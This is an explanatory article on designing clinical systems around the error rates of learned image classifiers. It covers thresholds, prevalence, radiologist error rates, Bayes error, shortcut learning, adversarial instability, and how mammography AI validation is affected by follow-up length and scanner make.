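# Designing human-machine systems around the known error rates of learned classifiers in high-stakes settings

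## Error rates, thresholds and prevalence

A learned classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes, using rules derived from labelled examples. Radiology departments use classifiers to look for cancer in mammograms, eye clinics use them to look for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, and some police forces use them to match faces on camera to faces on a list. All these classifiers make errors. Where an error can harm someone's health or take away their liberty, the usual precaution is to have a person check the output. The classifier, the people who use it and the rules that connect them form a human-machine system. The system should be judged by its joint result, because a cancer that the classifier flags is still missed if the radiologist dismisses the flag.

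*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, advises designers to treat the model as an unreliable component. Any prediction may be wrong, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage from errors. To design for this, they need to know what published error rates measure, because a classifier that is very useful in one clinic can be a nuisance in another.

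### From an image to a score

For images, the classifier is commonly a convolutional neural network, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The network's first layer slides a much smaller grid, called a kernel and typically three by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies each number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern, such as a vertical or horizontal edge. The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Later layers repeat these steps on the maps from earlier layers, so they respond to larger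 and more complex patterns. The last layers combine the results into one weighted sum, z, and for a two-class task a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns z into the score, a number between 0 and 1.

Nobody writes the kernels by hand. During training the network scores images whose labels are already known, and a loss function measures the gap between scores and labels. Each adjustable number w in the network, of which there may be millions, then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

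w := w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The labels are the procedure's only source of information about disease, so the network learns the mistakes in them too.

### From a score to a decision

A score of 0.3 does not tell a clinic what to do. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags the input, and each case then ends in one of four ways:

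- true positive (TP): the person is ill and the classifier flags the case
- false negative (FN), or miss: the person is ill and the classifier does not flag the case
- false positive (FP), or false alarm: the person is not ill and the classifier flags the case
- true negative (TN): the person is not ill and the classifier does not flag the case

Telling these apart requires a reference standard, meaning the test or follow-up that counts as the truth, such as a biopsy. Two rates follow from the counts:

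sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag, and the false alarm rate is one minus specificity.

Moving the threshold improves one error rate and worsens the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The score is PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland. The example involves no machine learning, but a threshold works the same way on any score.

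| Flag at or above (ng/mL/cc) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 3% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 57% |

At the middle setting, the test finds 489 significant cancers and misses 10, but it also flags 1,400 men without significant cancer. At the highest setting, it spares many more of those men a biopsy but misses more than a quarter of the significant cancers.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. But a system in use operates at a single point on the curve, and the area does not show which point that is or whether it is a good one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues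 (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no value of the area is enough to call a model useful.

Their alternative is to derive the threshold from the consequences of acting. Suppose that treating an ill person brings a benefit B and that treating a healthy person does a harm H. For a patient whose probability of illness is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H. The threshold t is therefore the probability at which the two are equal:

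t / (1 − t) = H / B

Van Calster and colleagues apply this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold is 10%, which implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. Discussions with clinicians in different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one at the low end and 1.5 at the high end. Competent doctors can differ more than tenfold on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and engineering cannot resolve that disagreement.

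In a validation study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold produced 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% and its specificity 64%.

A threshold of 10% only means what it appears to mean if the model is calibrated, that is, if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies:

P(ill | score = s) = s, for every score s

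If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a score of 0.1 should turn out to be ill. ADNEX ranked the women well, with an area under the curve of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Because ranking and calibration are separate properties, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ROC curve unchanged, but the 10% rule would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the new patients' outcomes, brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, but this kind of correction cannot improve the ranking. A neural network's score also lies between 0 and 1, but it needs to be checked against outcomes before it is treated as a probability.

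### Why prevalence changes what a flag means

Sensitivity and specificity both start from the patient's true condition, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. A doctor looking at a flag needs the reverse, the chance that the flag is right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

It depends on prevalence, the share of all the people examined who are ill:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

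Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 are ill. It flags 45 of the ill people and misses 5. It also flags 4% of the 9,950 healthy people, or 398, so only about 10% of its 443 flags are correct. Suppose the same classifier, at the same threshold, then screens 10,000 patients whom doctors have referred because of symptoms, 20% of whom are ill. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 1,800 ill patients and 320 healthy ones, so about 85% of its flags are correct.

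| Per 10,000 people | Screening (0.5% ill) | Referred patients (20% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 5 | 200 |
| False alarms | 398 | 320 |
| True negatives | 9,552 | 7,680 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 85% |

The same classifier creates a different job in each setting for the person who checks its flags. In screening, that person dismisses about nine flags in ten and may come to expect a false alarm every time. Among referred patients, most flags are right, and the main concern becomes missed cases. One in 39 referred patients without a flag is ill, compared with about one in 1,900 people without a flag in screening.

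Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, does not show this. The classifier in the screening example is 96% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate.

The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat that as sound for practical purposes, but both can shift because sicker populations often contain a different mix of patients, including healthy people who are harder to tell from ill ones. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. If that slope held from 0.5% to 20% prevalence, between about 62% and 79% of the flags in the second column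 would be correct. So 85% is better read as an upper estimate, and a hospital that takes over a classifier from a screening programme has reason to measure the classifier's specificity again.

### How often people are wrong

A classifier's error rates should be compared with those of the person who would otherwise do the work. Mammography has unusually good data on human error rates, because many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every image and later learn which women developed cancer. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) followed 54,808 women in the Copenhagen region. The first reader had a sensitivity of 65.6% and the second 61.6%. After the two settled their disagreements, sensitivity was 72.0% and specificity was 97.6%. Cancers found within two years of a negative screen count as misses in these sensitivities, though some were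 perhaps not visible at the time of the screen. In a recent Swedish trial, double reading without a classifier reached a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

The Danish counts also show that an error rate depends on which cases it counts. The final double reading was wrong about 1,450 of 54,808 women, or 2.6%, but it missed 28% of the cancers. The first figure is small only because nearly all the women were healthy. The same arithmetic helps to reconcile two error rates that often appear together in the radiology literature. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, gives a rate of 3–5% in daily work and an average of 30% in retrospective studies. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports errors on 33% of films that contain an abnormality, against roughly 4% in ordinary practice, where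 many films are normal. A radiologist's 4% is therefore not comparable with a classifier's 10% miss rate, which counts only cases with an abnormality.

Accuracy also varies widely between individuals. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports that when 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, their sensitivities ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificities from 34% to 85%. About 15% of the readings were of women with cancer, far more than in real screening, so these levels do not apply to a clinic, but so wide a range is hard to attribute to the test set alone. Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. Brady cites an experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal scans without knowing who had reported them before. They disagreed substantially with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases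 and with their own in 32%. He prefers the word "discrepancy" for many such cases, since competent doctors can reasonably differ over an image.

Outside imaging the figures rest on reviewers who reread medical records and judge whether a doctor missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis.

- In English general practice, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* found such opportunities in 4.3% of 2,057 consultations.
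- For outpatients in the United States, Sánchez cites an estimate of 5.08%.
- Among 347 medical inpatients in Swiss hospitals, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found at least one error in 15%, with a confidence interval of 11.6% to 19.1%. The two reviewers at first disagreed about 48 of the patients.

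Diagnostic error rates are most disputed for emergency departments. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a review for the US government by Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, put the rate at about 1 patient in 18. MDedge reported that nine professional organisations of emergency physicians objected in a joint letter, calling the review misleading and incomplete. A later study of older patients on Medicare, *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, found a rate of 3.2%. This does not directly contradict the 1 in 18, because the study started from people admitted to hospital with one of ten dangerous conditions and looked back nine days for a missed chance to diagnose the condition.

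Classifiers, then, can outperform human diagnosticians in some tasks, though human accuracy has been poorly measured in many. A classifier that misses one cancer in ten may still do better than the people now reading the images, provided that it does not produce more false alarms than they can handle.

### Ways of connecting the two

A hospital can combine a classifier with its staff in four basic ways:

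- The machine advises: a person decides each case with the classifier's output in view.
- The machine reads independently: classifier and person judge the case separately, and a rule or a further reader settles disagreements.
- The machine sorts cases: its score determines which cases people read, how soon, or how many people read them.
- The machine decides alone: its output takes effect without anyone checking the individual case.

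The machine's role determines what happens to the 5 misses and 398 false alarms in the screening example. If it advises a radiologist and fails to flag a tumour, the radiologist may overlook it too because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. If it acts as an independent reader, whoever settles disagreements between readers must deal with its false alarms. If it sorts cases, some of the 5 may be among those that nobody reviews. If it decides alone, all 5 people receive a clean result and 398 healthy people go on to further tests. Better training can lower these numbers but not to zero, because some ill and healthy people produce images that no classifier could tell apart. The error that remains even for the best possible classifier is called the Bayes error.

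## Why learned classifiers keep making errors

The Bayes error is one of four parts that make up a classifier's error rate. The other three come from the design of the model, the number of training examples and the training itself. To separate them, compare the error rates of four classifiers on the whole population that a clinic serves:

- R₀, for the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible guess for every input
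- R₁, for the best network of the chosen design, for instance with a given number of layers
- R₂, for the network of that design that best fits the available training examples
- R₃, for the network that training actually delivers

The error rate that the clinic experiences is then

R₃ = R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂)

R₀ is the Bayes error. R₁ − R₀ is the error added by the model's design. For example, a model limited to straight boundaries cannot separate a disc from the ring around it. R₂ − R₁ is the error added by finite data, because the best fit to a few thousand patients also fits chance patterns among them. R₃ − R₂ is the error added by imperfect training, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps and may stop short of the best fit. This last difference can be negative, because a network that fits its examples a little less closely sometimes does better on new patients.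 A more flexible design, more examples and better training each reduce one of these added errors, but none of them changes R₀.

A more flexible model can also increase error from other sources. In *The Art of Misclassification*, Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) trained networks on an artificial task with a single variable x between 0 and 1. A case belongs to the first class with probability x, so even the Bayes classifier is right only 75% of the time. A six-layer network did worse than a much smaller three-layer one, although both had plenty of data and the larger network can in theory represent more complex functions. The result shows that a network can do worse than the Bayes classifier for reasons unrelated to ambiguous inputs. It isn't evidence against large networks in general, because they trained both networks without the usual penalties on complexity.

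### How the inputs set the floor

Let P(k | x) be the probability that a case with input x belongs to class k. The best guess for that input is the class with the largest probability, and this guess is wrong with probability one minus that largest value. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, define the Bayes error as the average of this quantity over all inputs:

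Bayes error = E[1 − max_k P(k | x)]

If seven in ten patients with indistinguishable images have cancer, the most accurate policy is to flag all ten and be wrong about three.

Suppose a blood test gives healthy people an average value of 0 and ill people an average value of 2. In both groups the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are equally common. The best threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. It misclassifies the 15.9% of people in each group whose values lie more than one standard deviation from their group's average in the direction of the other group. No learning method can achieve a lower error rate with this test, however many patients it learns from.

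Averaging the results of two tests of this quality, whose random variation is independent, leaves the groups two units apart but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The threshold is then 1.41 standard deviations from each group's mean, and the lowest possible error falls to 7.9%. With n such tests, the lowest possible error is Φ(−√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function.

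| Independent tests | Bayes error | False alarm rate at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 36% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The Bayes error therefore depends on the inputs, and a clinic can lower it by measuring more. How much a second test helps depends on how independent its random variation is from that of the first. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, the Bayes error falls only to 12.4%, and if the second test duplicates the first, the error does not fall.

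The last column of the table is often more useful to a clinic than the Bayes error, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If only 0.5% of people are ill, as in the earlier screening example, the classifier that makes the fewest errors with the single blood test flags only people with values above about 3.65. Its error rate is 0.49%, but it misses 95% of the ill. A low Bayes error in screening can simply mean that the disease is rare.

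*Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* gives two reasons why inputs can be ambiguous. Sometimes the measurements leave out what distinguishes the classes, as with the single blood test. In other cases the classes overlap. For example, the lower-case letter l and the numeral 1 have the same shape in many fonts, and only context distinguishes them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes such an overlap in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, between the classes "tusker" (any animal with tusks) and "African elephant". A network that answers "tusker" for a photograph labelled "African elephant" is right, but the standard score counts its answer as an error. Clearer class definitions would remove errors of this kind, but better images would not.

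### Estimating the floor from people's uncertainty

Nobody can compute the Bayes error of a real diagnostic task directly from its definition, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it from soft labels. A hard label assigns an image to one class, while a soft label gives the probability c that the image belongs to it. In a two-class task, the best guess for image i is wrong with probability min(c_i, 1 − c_i), so the estimate for n images is the average:

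estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σ min(c_i, 1 − c_i)

Three images with soft labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 give an estimated minimum error rate of (0.1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 20%. The method requires only the labels, not the images or a trained model, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any scans. If the soft labels are exact, an estimate from 10,000 labels will be within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

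In practice, researchers ask many people to classify the same image and use the share of votes as the soft label. Ishida and colleagues did this for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They put shirts, coats, dresses and similar garments in one class and everything else in the other, and estimated a Bayes error of 3.5%. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 3.9% against labels drawn from the same votes, so by this estimate a better classifier could lower the error by only about 0.4 percentage points.

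The method gave an impossible answer for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Its estimate of the Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of one network that separated the animals from the vehicles. Ishida and colleagues trace the contradiction to the votes. The makers of CIFAR-10 found the photographs by searching for the name of each class and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, but the voters saw only the shrunken versions. Their votes therefore reflected how hard people find it to recognise tiny pictures rather than how much information the pictures contain.

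Radiologists' votes could mislead in the same way. Ishida and colleagues expect medical images to have a higher Bayes error than everyday photographs because even experts disagree about them. But disagreement can come from the radiologists as well as from the image. In Brady's example, radiologists contradicted about a third of their own earlier reports when they reread the same scans, so votes like theirs could make the estimated Bayes error too high. The estimate can also be too low, because if a tumour leaves no visible trace, every radiologist will call the image normal and the error won't be counted.

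Having few votes per image also lowers the estimate. With one vote per image, every soft label is 0 or 1, and the estimated Bayes error is exactly zero. With three votes on an image whose true probability is 0.2, the expected contribution is 0.16 instead of 0.2. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias shrinks quickly when the classes are well separated. With about 50 votes per image, as in CIFAR-10, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. But such data are scarce. Before collecting their own votes on clothing, Ishida and colleagues knew of only one large dataset with more than ten annotations per item.

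Ushio and colleagues propose isotonic calibration for soft labels that are systematically distorted. It adjusts the soft labels to agree as closely as possible with known hard labels, without changing their order. If the distorted labels rank the cases correctly, the corrected estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the data grow. Calibration without correct ranking does not guarantee an accurate estimate. For example, if two equally common classes never overlap and every case has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimate of 50% when the true Bayes error is zero. Isotonic calibration made the CIFAR-10 estimate far more plausible. Using it for a medical task would first require an argument that doctors' confidence ranks the cases correctly, which cannot be checked directly.

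### Shortcuts and blind spots

Even a network that comes close to the Bayes error in one hospital may do badly in another. Training favours any pattern that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the disease. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

A collection of chest X-rays might come half from a referral centre, where 40% of the images show pneumonia, and half from a general hospital, where 2% do. If each hospital's machine stamps its own marker in the corner, a network could score images by the marker alone, giving every image from the referral centre the higher score. About 95% of the pneumonia cases come from the referral centre, but only 38% of the other images do, so the area under the ROC curve would be 0.79. Within either hospital, the same network would do no better than chance.

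Testing on more images from these two hospitals would not expose the problem, because the marker predicts pneumonia there too. Even the Bayes classifier for the pooled images would use the marker, so collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals would not help. The errors appear after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a classifier and the data it is later used on. Developers could crop out the marker, but only if they noticed it, and they might miss a subtler difference between two scanners.

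A convolutional network's structure affects which patterns it finds. Its small, sliding kernels build in an assumption that useful patterns are local and look much the same wherever they occur. This assumption suits most photographs, but it also fits a stamped marker, because the marker is a compact shape with sharp edges.

Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, looked for patterns that convolutional networks fail to learn. They hid the correct answer in every CIFAR-10 picture by making very faint changes, for example to one fixed pixel, a randomly chosen pixel or the average brightness. A 56-layer convolutional network classified 84.9% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and its accuracy stayed at 84.9% with each of six ways of hiding the answer. Much simpler models, using only a quarter of the data, reached 100% on five of the six and 98.4% on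 the other. The convolutional network learned the single-pixel signal easily when the rest of the picture was blank. In a full picture, the surrounding detail seems to have obscured the signal.

These signals were artificial, and Hoffer and colleagues point out that a designer who knew about a particular signal could change the network to detect it. In medicine, the designer may not know about the signal. If a disease has a sign that is tiny or spread thinly over the whole image, a convolutional network could miss it and still score well overall, and the developers might conclude that the remaining errors are Bayes error.

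### Accurate but unstable networks

A network that classifies every test image correctly can also be unstable, meaning that its answer changes after an alteration far too small to affect the true class. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that, for certain classification tasks, any training procedure that fixes the network's architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each) in advance yields a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. Networks that are both accurate and stable nevertheless exist for the same tasks.

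The proof constructs tasks in which two numbers in each input matter. The first determines the true class. Its range is divided into bands that alternate between the two classes and become narrower towards zero. The second has no effect on the true class, but in the training and test data it happens to be zero for one class and very slightly above zero for the other, so the class can be read from it.

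The networks in the theorem set negative values to zero between layers, like the convolutional networks described earlier. Such a network computes a function made up of straight pieces, and its architecture limits how many there are. With enough examples, the data cover more bands than the network has pieces, so it cannot classify every example correctly from the first number alone. It can do so by using the second number, but then a tiny change in that number reverses its answer, although the true class stays the same. A larger network could follow the bands and be stable, but its size would have to grow with the data, which a fixed architecture does not allow.

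The second number plays the same role as the hospital marker in the X-ray example. Changing the loss function does not help, because the theorem covers every network with the given architecture, however it was trained. A companion theorem shows that, for some training sets, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm can find it with probability greater than one half.

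In a University of Cambridge news item, Hansen called the instability of many AI systems "a major liability" in high-risk areas such as disease diagnosis. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it concerns families of tasks that Bastounis and colleagues constructed for the proof. It does not give the frequency of errors on ordinary inputs, and it guarantees that a network can classify all the training and test examples correctly, however large the test set.

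The theorem also requires far more data than is used in practice. The amount grows with the product of the layer sizes, each increased by one, raised to the power 3/2. For two hidden layers of 100 units, this is about a million examples, apart from a constant that the theorem does not specify. For ten such layers, it is about 10³⁰. Bastounis and colleagues cite many experiments that found instability in real networks trained on far less data, so the practical problem does not depend on their proof. But for a scanner's random noise to cause such an error, it would have to produce one of the harmful changes by chance, and only measurements on real images can establish how often that happens.

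### Whether a classifier can be free of errors

Carlos Gershenson, a complex systems researcher, argues in *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (The Conversation, 2025; republished by Stuff South Africa) that errors in medical AI will persist. He explains that different diseases can cause the same symptoms, and the same disease can cause different symptoms in different people. A fever may come from a respiratory or a digestive illness, and a cold may or may not bring a cough. Two patients who need different treatment can therefore have identical records, and a classifier that uses only the records must give both the same output.

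Gershenson's group tried to predict which students at Mexico's national university would finish their degrees on time. It had data on more than half a million students, but the best algorithms were right only about 80% of the time. Among the many students with the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status, some finished on time and others did not. Gershenson adds that more data bring diminishing returns, and that unemployment, pregnancy or a death in the family after the first year can make any prediction wrong.

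The article is based on a study by Franco and colleagues, including Gershenson, which defines an upper limit on the accuracy any classifier can reach in a given task. The study estimates this limit by taking the cases closest to each case in the data, calculating the share that belongs to their most common class, and averaging these shares. Although the study presents its measure in terms of entropy, the estimate amounts to one minus the Bayes error.

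For most of the real datasets tested, the estimated limit was close to the best model's accuracy, but for several, models exceeded it, so the estimate was too low. In one of these, a dataset of car evaluations, six recorded attributes fully determine the label, so the true limit is 100%. The estimate was well below the models' accuracy because there were too few cases for each combination of attributes, and the method had to count neighbours with different labels. The method also failed on handwritten digits, where a 1 and a 7 can be close in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A low estimate can therefore mean that the method measured similarity badly, and a hospital should not take it as proof that a classifier has reached its limit.

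Gershenson's reasoning is sound for a fixed set of records, but it does not set a limit for medicine as a whole, because new measurements can add information. Age, weight and height may not distinguish an Alaskan malamute from a Doberman, to use one of his examples, but a photograph would. Similarly, a chest X-ray or a laboratory test may separate two patients with the same fever. His argument is stronger for predictions about the future, such as whether a student will graduate or a tumour will return, because part of the cause may not yet exist when the classifier makes its prediction.

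Some data can, in principle, be classified without error. *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) derives the ceiling on accuracy from the overlap between positive and negative cases, and the car evaluations have no overlap. An error rate of 0.05% on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles is 5 mistakes in 10,000 pictures. Error rates have also kept falling. Of the four networks that Ishida and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, the newer ones made fewer errors, and the newest made the fewest. However, its error rate was much higher on a fresh set of similar photographs, so part of its success may have come from the original test set being familiar.

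Nobody can prove that a classifier's error rate on natural images is zero, because a finite test can always miss a rare failure and the next hospital may have a different scanner. The actual rate could still be 1 in 6 or 1 in 2,000. A clinic that examines 10,000 people a year would have about 1,700 errors at the first rate and 5 at the second.

Gershenson suggests that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake. Whether it can help depends on which of the four parts of the error rate caused the mistake. A doctor may recognise a tumour that a network missed because of poor training or a shortcut. But a doctor who has only the same image is subject to the same Bayes error, and can get below it only with further information, such as an earlier scan or a conversation with the patient.

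## How well an error rate can be known before use

A hospital has to estimate a classifier's error rate on future patients by counting errors in a sample of past cases. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is small, and a statistical interval around the estimate accounts for that risk. It can also be wrong because the sample has incorrect labels or differs from the hospital's own patients, and no interval calculated from the sample accounts for those problems.

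### What a sample can show

Suppose a classifier finds 95 of the 100 cancers in a test set. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but a different 100 cancers would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method sets its two limits as follows:

- the lower limit is the sensitivity at which finding 95 or more of 100 cancers would have a probability of 2.5%
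- the upper limit is the sensitivity at which finding 95 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%

The limits for sensitivity here are about 89% and 98%, so the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to over 11%. Ten times as many cancers would narrow the interval to roughly a third of its width, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size. Only the cancers count towards sensitivity, so if 0.5% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, a test with 100 cancers requires about 20,000 women.

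When a test finds no errors at all, the number of cases determines how high the true rate could still be. If that rate is p, the probability of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without an error, the rate could still be 0.1%, or ten errors a year in a clinic that sees 10,000 patients a year. The number n must count only the cases in which the error could have happened. Among 3,000 screening mammograms there might be 15 cancers, and a classifier that finds all 15 could still have a miss rate of 18% (the exact limit, which 3/n approximates as 20%).

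For very rare errors, the numbers soon become impractical.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases needed | Time to collect them at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 years |

A single error during the test raises the required number of cases by more than half. If an error is so serious that it must not happen more than once in a million cases, testing the classifier alone will not provide enough assurance. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would together fail once in a million cases if their failures were independent, and 3,000 cases without an error are enough to test each safeguard. But testing them separately cannot show that their failures are independent.

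### When the reference standard is wrong

A confidence interval is calculated as if every label in the test set were correct. When a disease is rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort the result. Suppose 50 of 10,000 people are ill, and the reference standard identifies all 50 but also labels 50 healthy people as ill. The standard is 99.5% accurate, yet a perfect classifier would appear to miss half the cases.

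Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. In cancer screening, women usually have a biopsy only after a suspicious result, so a missed cancer is labeled cancer-free unless it is diagnosed later. If a classifier flags 45 of 50 cancers and only two of the five it misses are diagnosed during follow-up, its measured sensitivity is 45/47, or 96%, instead of 90%.

The length of follow-up therefore matters a great deal. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, calculated the sensitivity of Swedish radiologists, at a specificity of 93%, for four follow-up periods. A woman counted as a cancer case if she was diagnosed within the given period after her mammogram.

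| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists' decisions were the same for each follow-up period. With 12 months of follow-up, most of the cancers counted are ones the radiologists found themselves, because their suspicion led to the diagnosis. With 48 months, the count includes tumours that may not have existed at the time of the mammogram. The Danish double readers' sensitivity of 72%, also based on two years of follow-up, is close to the Swedish 24-month figure.

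The choice of follow-up period can determine whether radiologists or AI systems appear to perform better. Radiologists outperformed all three AI systems in the study at 12 and 24 months, but performance was about equal at 36. Schurz and colleagues regard 36 months as the shortest period that does not favour the radiologists. However, an equal result would indicate a fair comparison only if radiologists and AI systems were equally good, which is what the comparison is supposed to find out. Their data do show clearly that sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods should not be compared.

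### Test sets with extra cases

Because cancers are rare in screening, researchers often build test sets with a much higher share of them. This need not distort sensitivity or specificity, but it inflates the positive predictive value. Schurz and colleagues tested whether weighting could correct for this. Their complete data for 2017 contained 867 examinations of women with cancer and about 40,000 of women without. A smaller set had the same 867 cancer examinations but only 4,334 of the others, and they gave the cancer-free examinations more weight to restore the original proportions. The results from the two sets were very similar.

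Without the weighting, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity would appear to be right in 82% of the cases it flags, but in the complete data it would be right in only 33% of them.

The correction works only if the cancer cases and the healthy cases come from the same population. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancers imaged on Philips machines with healthy examinations from GE machines, the AI systems' areas under the ROC curve rose. They fell when the cancers came from GE machines and the healthy examinations from Philips machines. In both cases, the make of machine was confounded with the presence of cancer, much as in shortcut learning.

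### Other scanners and other hospitals

Testing a classifier on one hospital's images gives little information about how it will perform under distribution shift. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a Swiss screening programme. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from six sites, which used three types of machine. The system scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers first applied a threshold of 23 to all of them.

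| Machine | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 67 of 74 | 90.5% (81.5–96.1%) | 76.9% |
| GE | 19 of 21 | 90.5% (69.6–98.8%) | 77.6% |
| Philips | 23 of 35 | 65.7% (47.8–80.9%) | 95.4% |
| All | 109 of 130 | 83.8% (76.4–89.7%) | 81.8% |

The overall sensitivity of 83.8% does not describe performance on any of the three machines well. Sensitivity was lower on Philips images than on Siemens images, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the two intervals do not overlap. Sensitivity was the same on GE and Siemens images, but the GE interval is twice as wide because it is based on only 21 cancers.

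The threshold was part of the problem. The median score was 3 on Philips images, compared with 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE, so a threshold of 23 was in effect much stricter for Philips. Lowering it to 16 for Philips images raised sensitivity to 77.1%, with a specificity of 92.0%. That still left 8 of the 35 cancers unflagged, whereas the radiologists had missed 2. The comparison favours the radiologists, because follow-up lasted only one year. The AI system also had an advantage, because Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one set of women and test them on another.

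An executive at the manufacturer told the researchers that most of the system's roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images, although differences in image processing could also be responsible. The system was nevertheless licensed for all three machines.

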